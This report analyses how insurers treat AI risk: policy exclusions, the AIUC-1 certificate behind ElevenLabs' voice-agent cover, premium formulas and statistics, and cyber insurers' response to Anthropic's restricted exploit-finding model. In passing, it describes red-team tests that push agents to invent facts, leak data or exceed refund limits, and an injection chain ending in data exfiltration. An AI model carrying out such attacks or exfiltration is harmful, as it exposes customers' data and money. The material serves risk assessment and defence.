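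Leung and colleagues found no relevant position for 969 pairs of threats and products. They coded 52.7% of the remaining 461 as covered, 27.5% as silent and 19.7% as excluded. These figures seem to contradict RAND's because the two studies count different things. RAND's researchers sorted insurers, most of which are silent, while Leung and colleagues counted pairs, and 14 of their 26 products expressly cover AI. Their count also gives a small specialist's policy the same weight as the whole market for standard cyber insurance, so the 52.7% does not measure the share of businesses, policies or losses with cover.

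If an insurer's website named a threat, Leung and colleagues coded it as covered without seeing the contract, and they describe their count of covered pairs as an upper bound. They read ISO's forms narrowly, coding only three threats as excluded, compared with 39 for Berkley's exclusion. They warn that a literal reading of "arising out of" in ISO's forms could exclude many more, so the gap between 3 and 39 exaggerates the difference between the two wordings.

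Neither study has data on how underwriters behave, because public policy wording does not show whether an underwriter asked for test results, charged less for good ones, or agreed to drop an exclusion after seeing them. If underwriters often dropped exclusions after seeing test results, the exclusions would put real pressure on buyers to test, but no published evidence shows that they do.

### The insurers' reasons, and the charge of withdrawal

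Insurers struggle mainly because they have little experience on which to base a price. Lyons adds that AI can turn an isolated mistake into thousands of identical claims. The Geneva Association, an insurer-funded think tank, tested generative AI against a standard list of conditions for insurability. The worst problems were the size of the largest possible loss, the size of the average loss, and insurers' ignorance of how their customers use AI. To illustrate the size of the average loss, CSIS cites awards and losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars for Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement.

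Insurers could learn more about how their customers use AI by asking them. In a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London market, the organisers found that underwriters collected little data on this. An insurer that excludes AI from its policies has even less reason to collect it.

The growth in lawsuits is another reason for the exclusions. According to Testudo's data, the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The 137% growth from 2024 to 2025 is more informative, because a cumulative total can only rise and hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021. Many of these lawsuits involve claims that an ordinary business would not face, though estimates of their share depend heavily on the source. In the database RAND examined, 150 of 249 lawsuits concerned intellectual property or the way developers had trained their models. In the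 broker Gallagher's analysis of Testudo's data, copyright and patent claims made up only about 23%.

Lam defends the exclusions on grounds that do not depend on lawsuits. Without them, he says, an underwriter who cannot price one part of a risk "might just walk away" from the whole. On this view, accepting the exclusion CG 40 47 lets a travel company stay covered if a customer slips on the office stairs.

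CSIS says insurers are "regulating by withdrawal". Fire insurers historically offered policies for buildings that met certain standards. A growing number of insurers are now securing the right to refuse to cover AI losses at any price, however careful the customer is. CSIS argues that many companies will treat uninsurable activities as forbidden, which would make insurers the most important regulators of American AI use without any legislature having chosen them.

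The description of the exclusions is fair, but the claim about their power is stronger than the evidence supports. CSIS itself says that today's blanket policies are generally agreed to cover AI and that exclusions could become normal at the next renewals. The filings also haven't visibly discouraged buyers. Rosanes cites a survey of contractors in which the share reporting a measurable business effect from AI rose from 17% in 2025 to 38% in 2026, while insurers were filing most of these exclusions.

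CSIS also reproduces a Geneva Association table, adapted from the broker Aon, which it calls a picture of the retreat. The table marks 90 of 112 combinations of AI risk and insurance type as "excluded". But it dates from October 2025, before ISO's forms took effect, and many of the exclusions reflect how insurers divide up risks. General liability insurance, for example, was never meant to cover patent infringement. CSIS proposes that governments license independent organisations that verify AI systems. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, sponsored the research.

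### What a blanket exclusion rewards

An insurer that attaches one of these exclusions does not require testing or ask about it. Cover depends on whether AI was involved in the loss, however carefully the AI was prepared. No developer is known to have changed a test or a release because of an exclusion.

Suppose Berkley's exclusion is in the travel company's errors and omissions policy, and the company is choosing between two refund agents. One makes a $300 mistake once in every 10,000 conversations, and the other once in every 1,000. Over 200,000 conversations a year, the first agent's mistakes cost $6,000 and the second's cost $60,000. The insurer doesn't pay for either agent's mistakes, so it has no reason to charge the company less for choosing the first.

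However, the company now bears the whole $54,000 difference. Under a silent policy, the insurer might have paid these claims without having asked about the agent. An exclusion therefore removes moral hazard. For frequent, measurable mistakes, it may make buyers more careful than silent cover does, but less careful than a policy whose price reflected test results and whose insurer could tell the customer what good results look like.

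That effect weakens as losses grow. A company with $2 million in assets cannot lose more than that, whether the judgment against it is for $3 million or $300 million, so it has little reason to pay for protection against the larger judgment. The loss also tends to stay with the customer rather than pass to the AI developer. CSIS notes that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for intellectual property claims.

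If anything, the exclusions are a small step backwards for frontier safety. A catastrophe that a model helped to cause would consist mainly of deaths, injuries and destroyed property, which fall under Coverage A. An insurer with silent cover has at least a remote financial interest in whether developers prevent such events. CG 40 47 lets the insurer exclude the risk, and it then loses that interest.

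### Whether exclusions create a market for tested AI

Supporters can answer that the exclusions are only the first stage. Once a business discovers that its ordinary policy no longer covers AI, it will want a separate one. An insurer selling that policy will want to know whether the AI works, so the exclusion would still lead to testing.

Cyber insurance is the precedent usually cited for these exclusions. Insurers removed data breaches from general policies, and a large specialist market grew, worth $16.6 billion in the United States according to Abraham and Sharkey, who expect AI cover to develop in the same way. CSIS says that the exclusions came first and the cyber policies second, but it also dates the first cyber policies to the late 1990s and ISO's exclusions to the two decades after. Businesses that lost cyber cover could therefore already buy a replacement. Rosanes reports that contractors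 who lose AI cover cannot buy a replacement from ordinary licensed insurers, and RAND found no standalone AI policy in those insurers' filings. The specialist AI policies on sale come through other channels.

A Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries suggests some demand for AI cover. More than 90% saw a need for it, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it, though their answers did not commit them to buying. Neil Kessler, chief executive of the wholesale broker CRC Specialty, thinks it may take actual losses to sell the product, because the harder conversation is about budgets (Snape, 2026, *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*). A business also will not look for replacement cover until it notices that an exclusion has removed some of what it had.

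Even strong demand would not guarantee testing. Some sellers require it. Munich Re insures a mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself, and AIUC requires a certificate for cover. But Testudo, which designed its policy for businesses that lose cover through ISO's exclusions, promised them a policy without "invasive, time-consuming audits". At its launch it also declined to insure AI developers, or vendors that customise a developer's model. A customer can therefore fill the gap with this policy without anyone examining the model. Buyers who dislike inspections will tend to prefer such a policy, as happened in cyber insurance.

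An insurer that keeps AI losses in its ordinary policies also has a reason to be interested in testing, because it will have to pay for those losses and wants to know how likely they are. CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven existing product lines in June 2026. Beazley's underwriters now ask customers structured questions about how they govern AI and make the answers a condition of cover. Those questions go to the deployer, and the model's developer does not have to answer them.

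## The AIUC-1 certificate and the insurance of ElevenLabs' voice agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) makes insurance depend on tests of the AI agent itself, whereas blanket exclusions and most insurers' questionnaires involve no such tests. A vendor earns a certificate under AIUC-1, a standard that AIUC wrote, and can then buy cover for losses its agents cause. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices and sells AI agents that talk to customers, was the first company to insure voice agents this way. ElevenLabs (2026) announced the policy on 11 February and said its platform had more than three million agents.

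AIUC hopes to influence more than voice agents. In *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, Goldman (2025) interviewed AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, who previously worked at Anthropic. Kvist considers regulation hard to get right, but thinks it would be a mistake to leave safety to companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose voluntary commitments are already slipping. He presents insurance as a third option that gives companies a financial reason to reduce risk.

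### What ElevenLabs bought

ElevenLabs gives one example of an insured loss, an agent telling a customer something incorrect. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, lists financial loss from hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and data leaks. AIUC's cover can also include intellectual property disputes, defamatory or harmful statements and faulty actions by an agent, according to the newsletter Why You Should Join. ElevenLabs hasn't published the policy, its limit or its premium, so outsiders cannot tell which of these losses the policy covers.

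The policy may also protect ElevenLabs' customers. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports that the policy can cover agents those customers deploy. If the travel company had built its refund agent on ElevenLabs' platform, the policy might pay when the agent promised a refund the company did not owe. ElevenLabs does not explain whether the travel company would first need its own certificate.

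How much the policy covers depends on whether it excludes faults in the underlying model, as Trout and colleagues advise. They count hallucinations among those faults, so an insurer that followed their advice strictly would exclude much of what a hallucination policy appears to cover. They suggest that the claims adjuster could look for the cause of a false statement by running the same prompt on the model without the vendor's additions, then checking the vendor's training data, instructions and document searches. If the model makes the same mistake on its own, it is the more likely cause.

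ElevenLabs says "leading insurers" provide the cover but does not name them. AIUC probably doesn't pay the claims. *AIUC-1 Explained* by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, cites media reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. AIUC acts as a managing general agent, a business that designs policies, sets prices and approves customers on behalf of an insurer. The insurer pays the claims, and AIUC earns a commission that may rise if claims stay low. Mindgard names Beazley as one of AIUC's partners but does not link it to the ElevenLabs policy.

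### How a vendor earns the certificate

AIUC-1 has 51 requirements in six areas. AIUC sent the July 2026 version and its own *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Detect attempts to manipulate the agent |
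| Safety | 12 | Have outside experts test for harmful answers every three months |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent from taking unauthorised actions |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who must approve a change of model |
| Society | 2 | Document safeguards against help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |

Limebear counts 130 detailed controls under these requirements in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide on ElevenLabs' website. Half are mandatory and half optional, depending on what the agent does.

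Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. It begins with a review of the vendor's agents, policies and safeguards, and the vendor fixes any gaps the review finds. AIUC then tests the live system with thousands of simulated conversations modelled on real failures, such as attempts to make the agent invent facts, leak data or misuse its tools. ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. An outside auditor also examines the vendor's controls and paperwork. The first accredited auditor was Schellman, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers the same service. The certificate lasts a year, with new technical tests every quarter and a full audit at renewal.

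AIUC's submission gives the example of an agent that tries to issue an unauthorised refund. The vendor shows that the agent can use only approved payment tools, within transaction limits, and that it logs every use. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed those limits. The report records what happened, what the vendor fixed and how the agent performed when retested. Human approval of each sensitive action is optional.

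Transaction limits are particularly useful to an insurer. If the agent cannot refund more than $500 at a time, a single wrong refund costs at most that much, however badly the model behaves. The vendor can set this limit without help from the model's developer.

Accounts differ on who decides whether to issue the certificate. Limebear says the auditor does. AIUC says it issues the certificate itself after reviewing the auditor's findings, and Schellman describes the same arrangement. Mindgard found no public rules on how long a vendor has to make repairs after failing a quarterly test, or when it loses the certificate. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers raise the premium or refuse renewal if a customer leaves problems unrepaired, but ElevenLabs has not disclosed whether its policy includes such a term.

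### What changed at ElevenLabs

ElevenLabs does not name any changes it made to pass certification. Its announcement describes simulated attacks before launch, filters that can end an unsafe call, and automated checks on every conversation, all presented as part of a safety framework it had built from the beginning. ElevenLabs may well have repaired faults during certification, since the process includes a stage for repairs, but it has not published a list of faults or any results from before any repairs.

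Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website and ElevenLabs customer, certified a voice agent that answers enquiries around the clock. ElevenLabs says that testing and "agent hardening", with help from its engineers, made the agent more secure. The process took four weeks, and Limebear reports that setting up the tests required less than two hours of engineering time. This suggests that the agent needed little rebuilding. ElevenLabs' platform already meets up to 75% of the requirements for agents that customers build on it.

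ElevenLabs also influenced the standard. It advises AIUC on the requirements for voice agents, and Mindgard reports that the January 2026 revision added many voice-specific controls, shortly before ElevenLabs announced its certificate. ElevenLabs runs millions of voice agents, so it has knowledge needed to write the standard, but it also has a reason to favour requirements it can already meet.

The certificate may help ElevenLabs more in winning customers than in getting insurance. Limebear tells vendors to expect AIUC-1 in buyers' security questionnaires, and ElevenLabs offers its own customers a quick path to certification. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends the certificate particularly to companies in regulated industries such as healthcare and finance. If a bank will not buy an uncertified agent, the lost contract could cost the vendor far more than a higher insurance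 premium would.

### One company, several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser considers this the scheme's most important weakness. He compares it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies gave inflated ratings to the companies that paid them. Zack Korman, a security researcher whom Zeltser cites, sees a conflict of interest at every step.

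AIUC's founders answer that its insurance business gives it a reason not to certify dangerous agents, because AIUC suffers too if an agent it certified causes losses. A credit rating agency did not lose a commission when a bond it had rated defaulted, so AIUC does have an incentive that the agencies lacked.

That incentive is weaker than the reply implies, because another company pays the claims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AIUC earns a 20% commission on a $100,000 premium and the agent later causes a $2 million loss. The insurer pays the $2 million and AIUC keeps its $20,000, although AIUC may lose a bonus for low claims and, if such losses continue, the insurer's business. The insurer therefore has a much stronger reason to check that AIUC's tests are strict. Neither company has published how the insurer does this.

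The auditors provide only a partial check. Schellman says it acts only as an independent assessor and has no conflicts of interest. But Zeltser points out that the vendor chooses its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. AIUC-1 also does not define "AI agent", so the vendor has considerable freedom to decide which system to submit for audit. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools and model version the audit covered. This matters especially for a platform with three million agents, because each customer can give its agent different instructions and connect it to different systems.

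AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises a similar objection to letting AI developers choose their own safety auditors. It argues for compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. AIUC's arrangement falls between the two, since the company that judges the agent stands to lose mainly its commission.

AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance, but its statement of interest did not mention that it sells insurance. In the same submission, it warned that relying on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence". The warning applies to AIUC too, because if its tests all miss the same fault, every agent it certifies could have that fault, and one insurer might be covering many of those agents.

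Kvist compared the scheme to car safety, telling Goldman, "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing." That is a good argument for outside tests, but AIUC's vendors are customers for both the certificate and the policy, whereas carmakers are not customers of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

### How Armilla and Munich Re use tests

Like AIUC, Armilla, a Canadian company that specialises in AI, combines testing with insurance and arranges cover on behalf of larger insurers. *Armilla AI*, a profile by the London insurance market Lloyd's, lists errors in algorithms, hallucinations and model drift (a decline in performance over time) among the risks Armilla covers. Armilla AI's *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance* names Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex as insurers behind the company's policies.

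According to GARP (2025), a risk managers' association, Armilla sells performance guarantees, backed by reinsurers, that AI vendors can offer their customers, and liability insurance for companies that deploy AI. Insure Your Agent, a website about AI insurance, reports that Armilla launched its liability cover in April 2025 and raised the limit to $25 million per organisation in January 2026. TBPN Digest's description of ElevenLabs' policy as the world's first for an AI agent is therefore doubtful. ElevenLabs itself claims only to be first with an AIUC-1 policy for voice agents, which is easier to accept.

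Armilla, like AIUC, both tests the AI and decides whether to insure it. According to Agent Insured, another specialist website, Chaucer's agreement with Armilla sets out which risks Armilla may accept, how much cover it may sell and what documents it must collect. Chaucer can also audit Armilla's decisions. These powers give Chaucer, which bears the loss, a way to control Armilla, which does the testing. However, Armilla does not combine testing and insurance with a public standard like AIUC-1.

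Munich Re, a large reinsurer, uses measurements differently in its aiSure product. Insure Your Agent's *Future Proof The Authority Stack* describes aiSure as parametric insurance, on sale since 2018, that pays according to measured performance. A parametric policy pays when an agreed number crosses a threshold, so the customer doesn't have to prove the cost of each mistake. For example, if a vendor guarantees that its software will catch 95% of fraudulent payments and the measured figure for the year is 91%, the policy would pay an agreed sum for the shortfall.

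The insurer then uses the test to settle claims as well as to decide whether to insure. A vendor cannot satisfy the insurer with one good result before the sale, because poor performance during the year costs the insurer money. This works best for tasks with clear right answers, such as fraud detection, where the right answer eventually becomes known. An agent that chats with customers can fail in many ways that nobody thought to measure, and Trout and colleagues expect performance guarantees to make up a shrinking share of AI cover.

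### How much demand there is

Sellers of AI insurance often cite the Geneva Association's survey of corporate insurance buyers. Armilla quotes it on its website, and Trout and colleagues use it to argue that insurers should expand. They find demand strongest among technology vendors, companies backed by private equity or venture capital, and professional businesses in finance, law and medicine.

Trout and colleagues cite another survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions. Insurance could help some of these companies go ahead, but others may prefer to buy a better product or wait for one. The survey does not show how many would buy a policy.

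Insurers may also misjudge their customers. In a survey of underwriters at Lloyd's, nearly half thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues see a worrying disconnect between the two figures. Part of the gap may exist because the surveys asked different questions, since a company could manage the risks of a simple chatbot adequately without a mature system for autonomous agents. Even so, the figures are a reason for underwriters to ask for evidence before assuming a customer is careful.

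Kvist told Goldman that insurance for AI agents would be a $500 billion market by 2030, about 30 times Abraham and Sharkey's figure for the American cyber insurance market. The first prominent buyer of this insurance has not disclosed what it paid.

### What underwriters are told to ask

Trout and colleagues offer the most detailed public guide to pricing this kind of insurance. Trout works for AIUC, so the method supports his employer's business. But an insurer could also use the method with another company's tests instead of AIUC-1.

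They want the underwriter to find out how the agent works before looking at any scores. This includes whether it works alone or with other agents, whether it handles text, speech or code, and how open-ended its task is. An agent that books appointments from a fixed list is easier to predict than one that may discuss anything a caller brings up.

Some questions are about the agent's permissions. Trout and colleagues recommend a "rule of two": an agent should have no more than two of the powers to read material from untrusted sources, to see private data, and to communicate externally or make important changes. An agent with all three could read a malicious message, look up a customer's records and send them to the attacker. The travel company's refund agent might easily have all three, because it reads customers' messages, sees their bookings and issues payments. The underwriter could ask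 the company to have a person approve the agent's payments.

The underwriter should also ask how often staff override the agent, whether they report near misses, and whether they can return to an earlier version after a bad update. Trout and colleagues also recommend chaos testing, in which testers deliberately break part of a system to see whether the fault spreads. For a group of agents, testers might feed false data to one and watch what the others do.

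### From test scores to a premium

In full, the formula that Trout and colleagues propose is:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms make up the expected loss, as in the earlier refund example. The insurer can estimate severity (the cost of an incident) from past incidents, including those that didn't involve AI, because a leak of customer records costs about as much whether an employee or an agent caused it. Performance evaluations can provide a first estimate of the probability. Insurers usually guess exposure (the amount of use) from a company's revenue, but the number of conversations would be a better measure.

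The system factor adjusts the price for the agent's design and safeguards. Trout and colleagues would give a larger discount for a defence that blocks a kind of attack by design than for a filter that an attacker might evade. Nuclear insurers have long varied premiums by up to about 40% based on their engineers' safety reports, a wider range than the discounts in cyber insurance. The sector factor is higher where mistakes are expensive, as in finance. The accumulation factor accounts for correlated losses from causes such as a fault in a shared model.

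Here is an example with invented numbers. A voice agent handles 4 million conversations a year. One conversation in a million goes badly wrong, at a cost of $50,000. The expected loss is:

$50,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 4,000,000 = $200,000

The agent has good safeguards, so the system factor is 0.9. It works in finance, where the factor is 1.2, and the accumulation factor is 1.1. With a 10% profit margin, the premium is:

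$200,000 × 0.9 × 1.2 × 1.1 ÷ 0.9 = $264,000

If the vendor halved the failure rate and the insurer accepted the new figure, the premium would fall to $132,000. Saving $132,000 a year would be a good reason to invest in safety. AIUC promises this kind of incentive in a statement quoted by Reinsurance News, which says the cost and availability of insurance are "tied directly to audit results". Neither AIUC nor ElevenLabs has published a premium before and after an improvement, so the actual discount is unknown.

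The accumulation factor adds $24,000 to the premium in this example. It is the part of the price most closely connected to the model's developer. An insurer could reduce it for vendors that chose a model with a better safety record, which would give that model's developer a selling point. Trout and colleagues do not describe such a discount.

### What 5,000 tests can show

The premium in the example depends on knowing that the agent fails once in a million conversations. About 5,000 tests cannot establish that rate, even if the agent passes every one.

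If the tests are a fair sample of the agent's ordinary conversations and its true failure rate is p, its chance of passing all 5,000 is (1 − p)^5,000. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.06%, or 600 failures per million conversations. After a perfect score, the insurer can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.06%. That limit is 600 times the rate in the example, and the same formula would give a premium of $158.4 million.

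The agent would have to pass about 3 million tests to bring the upper bound down to one in a million. The vendor could not use another 5,000 tests to prove that it had halved the failure rate, because both versions of the agent would almost certainly pass them all. A full year of use might not be enough proof either. At one failure in a million, 4 million conversations a year would produce four failures on average, but about 24% of years would have two or fewer by chance alone.

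The bound is even looser for each kind of failure. If ElevenLabs' 5,835 tests were spread evenly over the 14 risk categories, each category had about 417. A perfect score in one category would show only that its failure rate was below roughly 0.7%. ElevenLabs says the results confirm "robustness" but does not report how many tests its agents failed.

AIUC's simulated attacks are also not a fair sample of ordinary use. An attacker who spends 20 minutes trying to trick the agent is far more likely to make it fail than a customer asking about opening hours, so the tests may exaggerate the everyday failure rate. They may also miss new kinds of failure, because AIUC bases them on known incidents. Many of the tests are variations on the same attack. Mindgard notes that the figure of 5,000 refers to coverage across categories, not 5,000 different techniques. If an agent resists one version of an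 attack, it will probably resist the next ten, so those ten are less informative than ten independent tests.

The tests are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If an agent leaks data in 100 of 5,000 attacks, and in only five after repairs, the vendor has made progress, and an insurer can reasonably refuse the first version and accept the second. The insurer can also use the attacks to check that transaction limits still work during an attack. For rare and expensive failures, however, the formula is less precise than it looks, and the discount has to depend largely on the insurer's judgment of the agent's design.

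### How far the standard reaches

Two other AI safety and security schemes partly overlap with AIUC-1. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is free, voluntary guidance. STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance, offers a certificate and focuses on cybersecurity. Trout and colleagues compare both with AIUC-1 and with the broader management standard ISO/IEC 42001. Their paper discloses that three of its authors work for AIUC and that the others take no position on AIUC-1's merits. The title page, however, lists four AIUC authors.

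| | AIUC-1 | NIST framework | STAR for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reliability tests | Required, with pass marks | Recommended, no pass marks | Required, no pass marks |
| Hallucinations | Specific safeguards and outside tests | Named as a risk, with suggested safeguards | Covered only by a general check on outputs |
| Revision | Every quarter | Every few years | Schedule unknown |
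| Main focus | AI agents in business use | All machine learning | Security across the AI supply chain |

AIUC-1 is useful to a company buying a refund agent because it is the only one of the three that makes a certificate depend on how well the agent performs. Outsiders will find the pass marks hard to assess, however, because the requirements AIUC sent to the Financial Stability Board contain no numerical scores for the performance tests. Frequent revision helps the standard keep up with new attacks, but certificates issued in different quarters may not be equivalent.

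NIST's framework may carry more weight in an American court. Trout and colleagues expect judges to look to it when deciding whether a company took reasonable care, partly because it is public and comes from a government agency. They think a certificate under a private standard would rarely settle such a case, but the test records behind it could help the company defend itself.

AIUC-1 has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it does not require them to run a test, add a safeguard or delay a release. The vendor has to assess its model supplier, but on criteria such as data handling, privacy, security and legal compliance.

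The two requirements in the "society" area, one on cyberattacks and one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, come closest to frontier safety. For each, the main control requires the vendor to supply the developer's own results from tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The vendor's own filters and monitoring are optional. AIUC's text sets no score that the model must reach and does not require anyone to repeat the developer's tests.

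A vendor could probably meet both requirements with a report the developer had already published. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some controls in this area. If AIUC-1 became common, a developer that published no test results might lose customers to one that did. This would push developers to disclose tests, and perhaps to run them, but a developer could comply as easily with alarming results as with reassuring ones.

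AIUC defended its focus on the finished agent to the Financial Stability Board, saying that tests of a model cannot show whether a bank has connected that model safely to its own systems. This is correct, so the travel company should care more about its refund agent's permissions than about the model's general scores. AIUC wants authorities and industry to work separately on better disclosure by model providers and on shared assurance.

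For now, ElevenLabs' insurance policy gives a developer little reason to change its safety work. Neither AIUC nor ElevenLabs reports that a developer ran a new test or altered a model to help ElevenLabs qualify.

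## How cyber insurers responded to Claude Mythos

The insurer behind ElevenLabs' policy covers a known agent that can be tested. Cyber insurers also face risk from models their customers have never used, because attackers might use those models against the customers. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. For that reason, it did not make the model generally available.

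According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems. None of them is an insurer. Anthropic gave the same access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them.

If criminals had a tool like Claude Mythos, claims could rise at every company that cyber insurers cover. Most insurers had no way to test the model and judge how serious the danger was.

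### The danger to every policyholder

Anthropic says Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. The maintainers of both systems fixed these flaws before Anthropic described them.

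An insurer's customers largely run the same software, so attackers who find a flaw in it first can use it against many policyholders at once. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re compares the situation to 2017, when attackers used hacking tools leaked from the US National Security Agency in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) also cites the broker's figures showing that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026.

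A company that installs updates once a week leaves a newly disclosed flaw open for three and a half days on average, more than eight times as long as that. The averages are an imperfect guide because attackers never exploit many of the flaws that researchers disclose. But even if the trend is only roughly right, it is a problem for insurers whose policy conditions give customers weeks to install an update.

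It also causes problems for annual policies. Tracey-Lee Kus, who runs the broker Aon's Global Broking Centre, told a conference that insurers base cyber prices on past claims and expect to have time to observe, analyse and respond. According to Insurance Times, Kus thinks this no longer works. An insurer that sold a one-year policy in March 2026 would normally have had to wait until the next March to raise its price for any risk it learned about in April.

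Some people suspected a marketing stunt. Tristan Fletcher, whose company uses AI to insure against changes in commodity prices, told Insurance Times that Mythos was probably a real advance presented in a way that flattered Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute's tests support the claim that the advance was real. Mythos performed strongly on offensive tasks, though OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, did about as well. Gallagher Re puts Chinese developers about six months behind American ones. Anthropic's restriction on Mythos therefore gave policyholders at most a few months to prepare.

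Project Glasswing could still reduce claims. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every policyholder that installs the update is safer. Cyber insurers never got software vendors to make such fixes by imposing conditions on policyholders. However, Anthropic says it started the project because of what it saw Claude Mythos do, and its announcement does not mention insurance.

### Gallagher Re's case for different tests

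Gallagher Re published *Anthropic's Fourth Way: Why Restricted AI Models Are a Challenge for Insurers* in June 2026. The "fourth way" is releasing a model only to a vetted group, rather than making it open-source, open-weight (anyone can download the trained model) or fully proprietary. Ed Pocock, the broker's global head of cyber security, accepts that Anthropic's restriction reflects a real concern about misuse, but he thinks an AI insurance market needs much better tests of models than it has.

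He objects that benchmarks measure what a model can do under controlled conditions. Insurers want to know "how models fail, how often they fail", and whether many customers' systems could fail together (Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*). A model with an excellent score may still invent a refund policy or produce different decisions in two identical cases.

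High benchmark scores are also becoming less useful to underwriters. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gets about 95% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gets about 98% on HumanEval, a programming test. When the leading models all score near the maximum, an insurer cannot use the scores to distinguish good risks from bad ones. Developers also increasingly train models on the test material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. Gallagher Re doubts that any fixed set of safeguards can cover the practically endless inputs a deployed system might receive.

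The broker also fears that chasing the same benchmarks will make models behave alike and share faults. Models still differ widely in how often they invent facts. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found rates from 22% to 94% across 26 leading models, as *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) reports. If that range holds in ordinary use, an underwriter would learn something by asking which model an applicant's agent runs on.

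Gallagher Re wants evaluators to test AI systems with realistic inputs and deliberate attacks, and to repeat the tests as models change. A developer can update the model behind a vendor's product, so the refund agent that a travel company tested in January may run on a different version in June. The tests should measure how often a system invents facts, how stable its decisions are, how it fails and whether separate deployments could fail together.

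The last of these is the hardest, because testing one agent cannot reveal it. An evaluator would have to give the same difficult requests to many customers' agents and count how often the agents failed on the same requests.

Insurers could perhaps afford testing on this scale. Gallagher Re notes that one run of the Intelligence Index, a set of tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, cost just under $5,000 for Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, an insurer could test ten models every month for about $600,000 a year, not including tests of customers' finished agents.

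### Whether the report asks anything of Anthropic

"If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced," Pocock told Mixides. That argument is convincing for a model that policyholders use, but less so for Mythos Preview, which only a few dozen organisations could use. The main danger from Mythos to an ordinary policyholder was that criminals would get a similar model. To price that risk, an insurer needs to know how soon attackers will have one and how fast its customers install updates, rather than how often Mythos invents facts.

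Gallagher Re asks developers for wider independent access because it considers the UK institute's published findings insufficient for pricing. Anthropic would lose nothing specific by refusing, because Gallagher Re is a broker, which arranges cover but does not refuse policies or set their prices. Gallagher Re suggests that insurers and reinsurers could reward transparency through their requirements, prices and policy wording, so the pressure on developers depends on whether insurers and reinsurers do so.

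Pocock warns that without better tests, insurers may treat a developer's size and brand as signs of safety. If he is right, insurers might favor a well-known developer that kept evaluators out over a lesser-known one that let them in.

This request also conflicts with frontier safety. Anthropic limited access so that fewer people could misuse the model. A handful of trusted evaluators would add little risk, but the insurance industry has hundreds of companies that might each want access. A shared evaluator that passed its findings to all of them would be safer and cheaper.

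Anthropic widened access later in the year. On 9 June, the day before the trade press reported Gallagher Re's argument, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5 but has much stronger safeguards against misuse. On 6 October, Anthropic opened its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualify for one of three tiers of access. An insurer's security staff might qualify, but Anthropic designed the tiers for security work, not for measuring insurance risk.

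The timing is also evidence against any influence from insurers. Anthropic had said in April that it wanted customers to use models of this class at scale once it had better safeguards, and that it would set up a verification programme for security professionals.

### What underwriters want to know

CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk for insurers, published a list of what an underwriter needs to know about a customer's AI. The list covers how widely the customer uses the AI, what other systems it may connect to, whether an outside firm built the workflows, whether there are rules for its use and whether its observed behaviour matches them, and whether it helps employees or replaces them. Every item concerns the policyholder, and the developer's own safety tests are not included, according to *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026).

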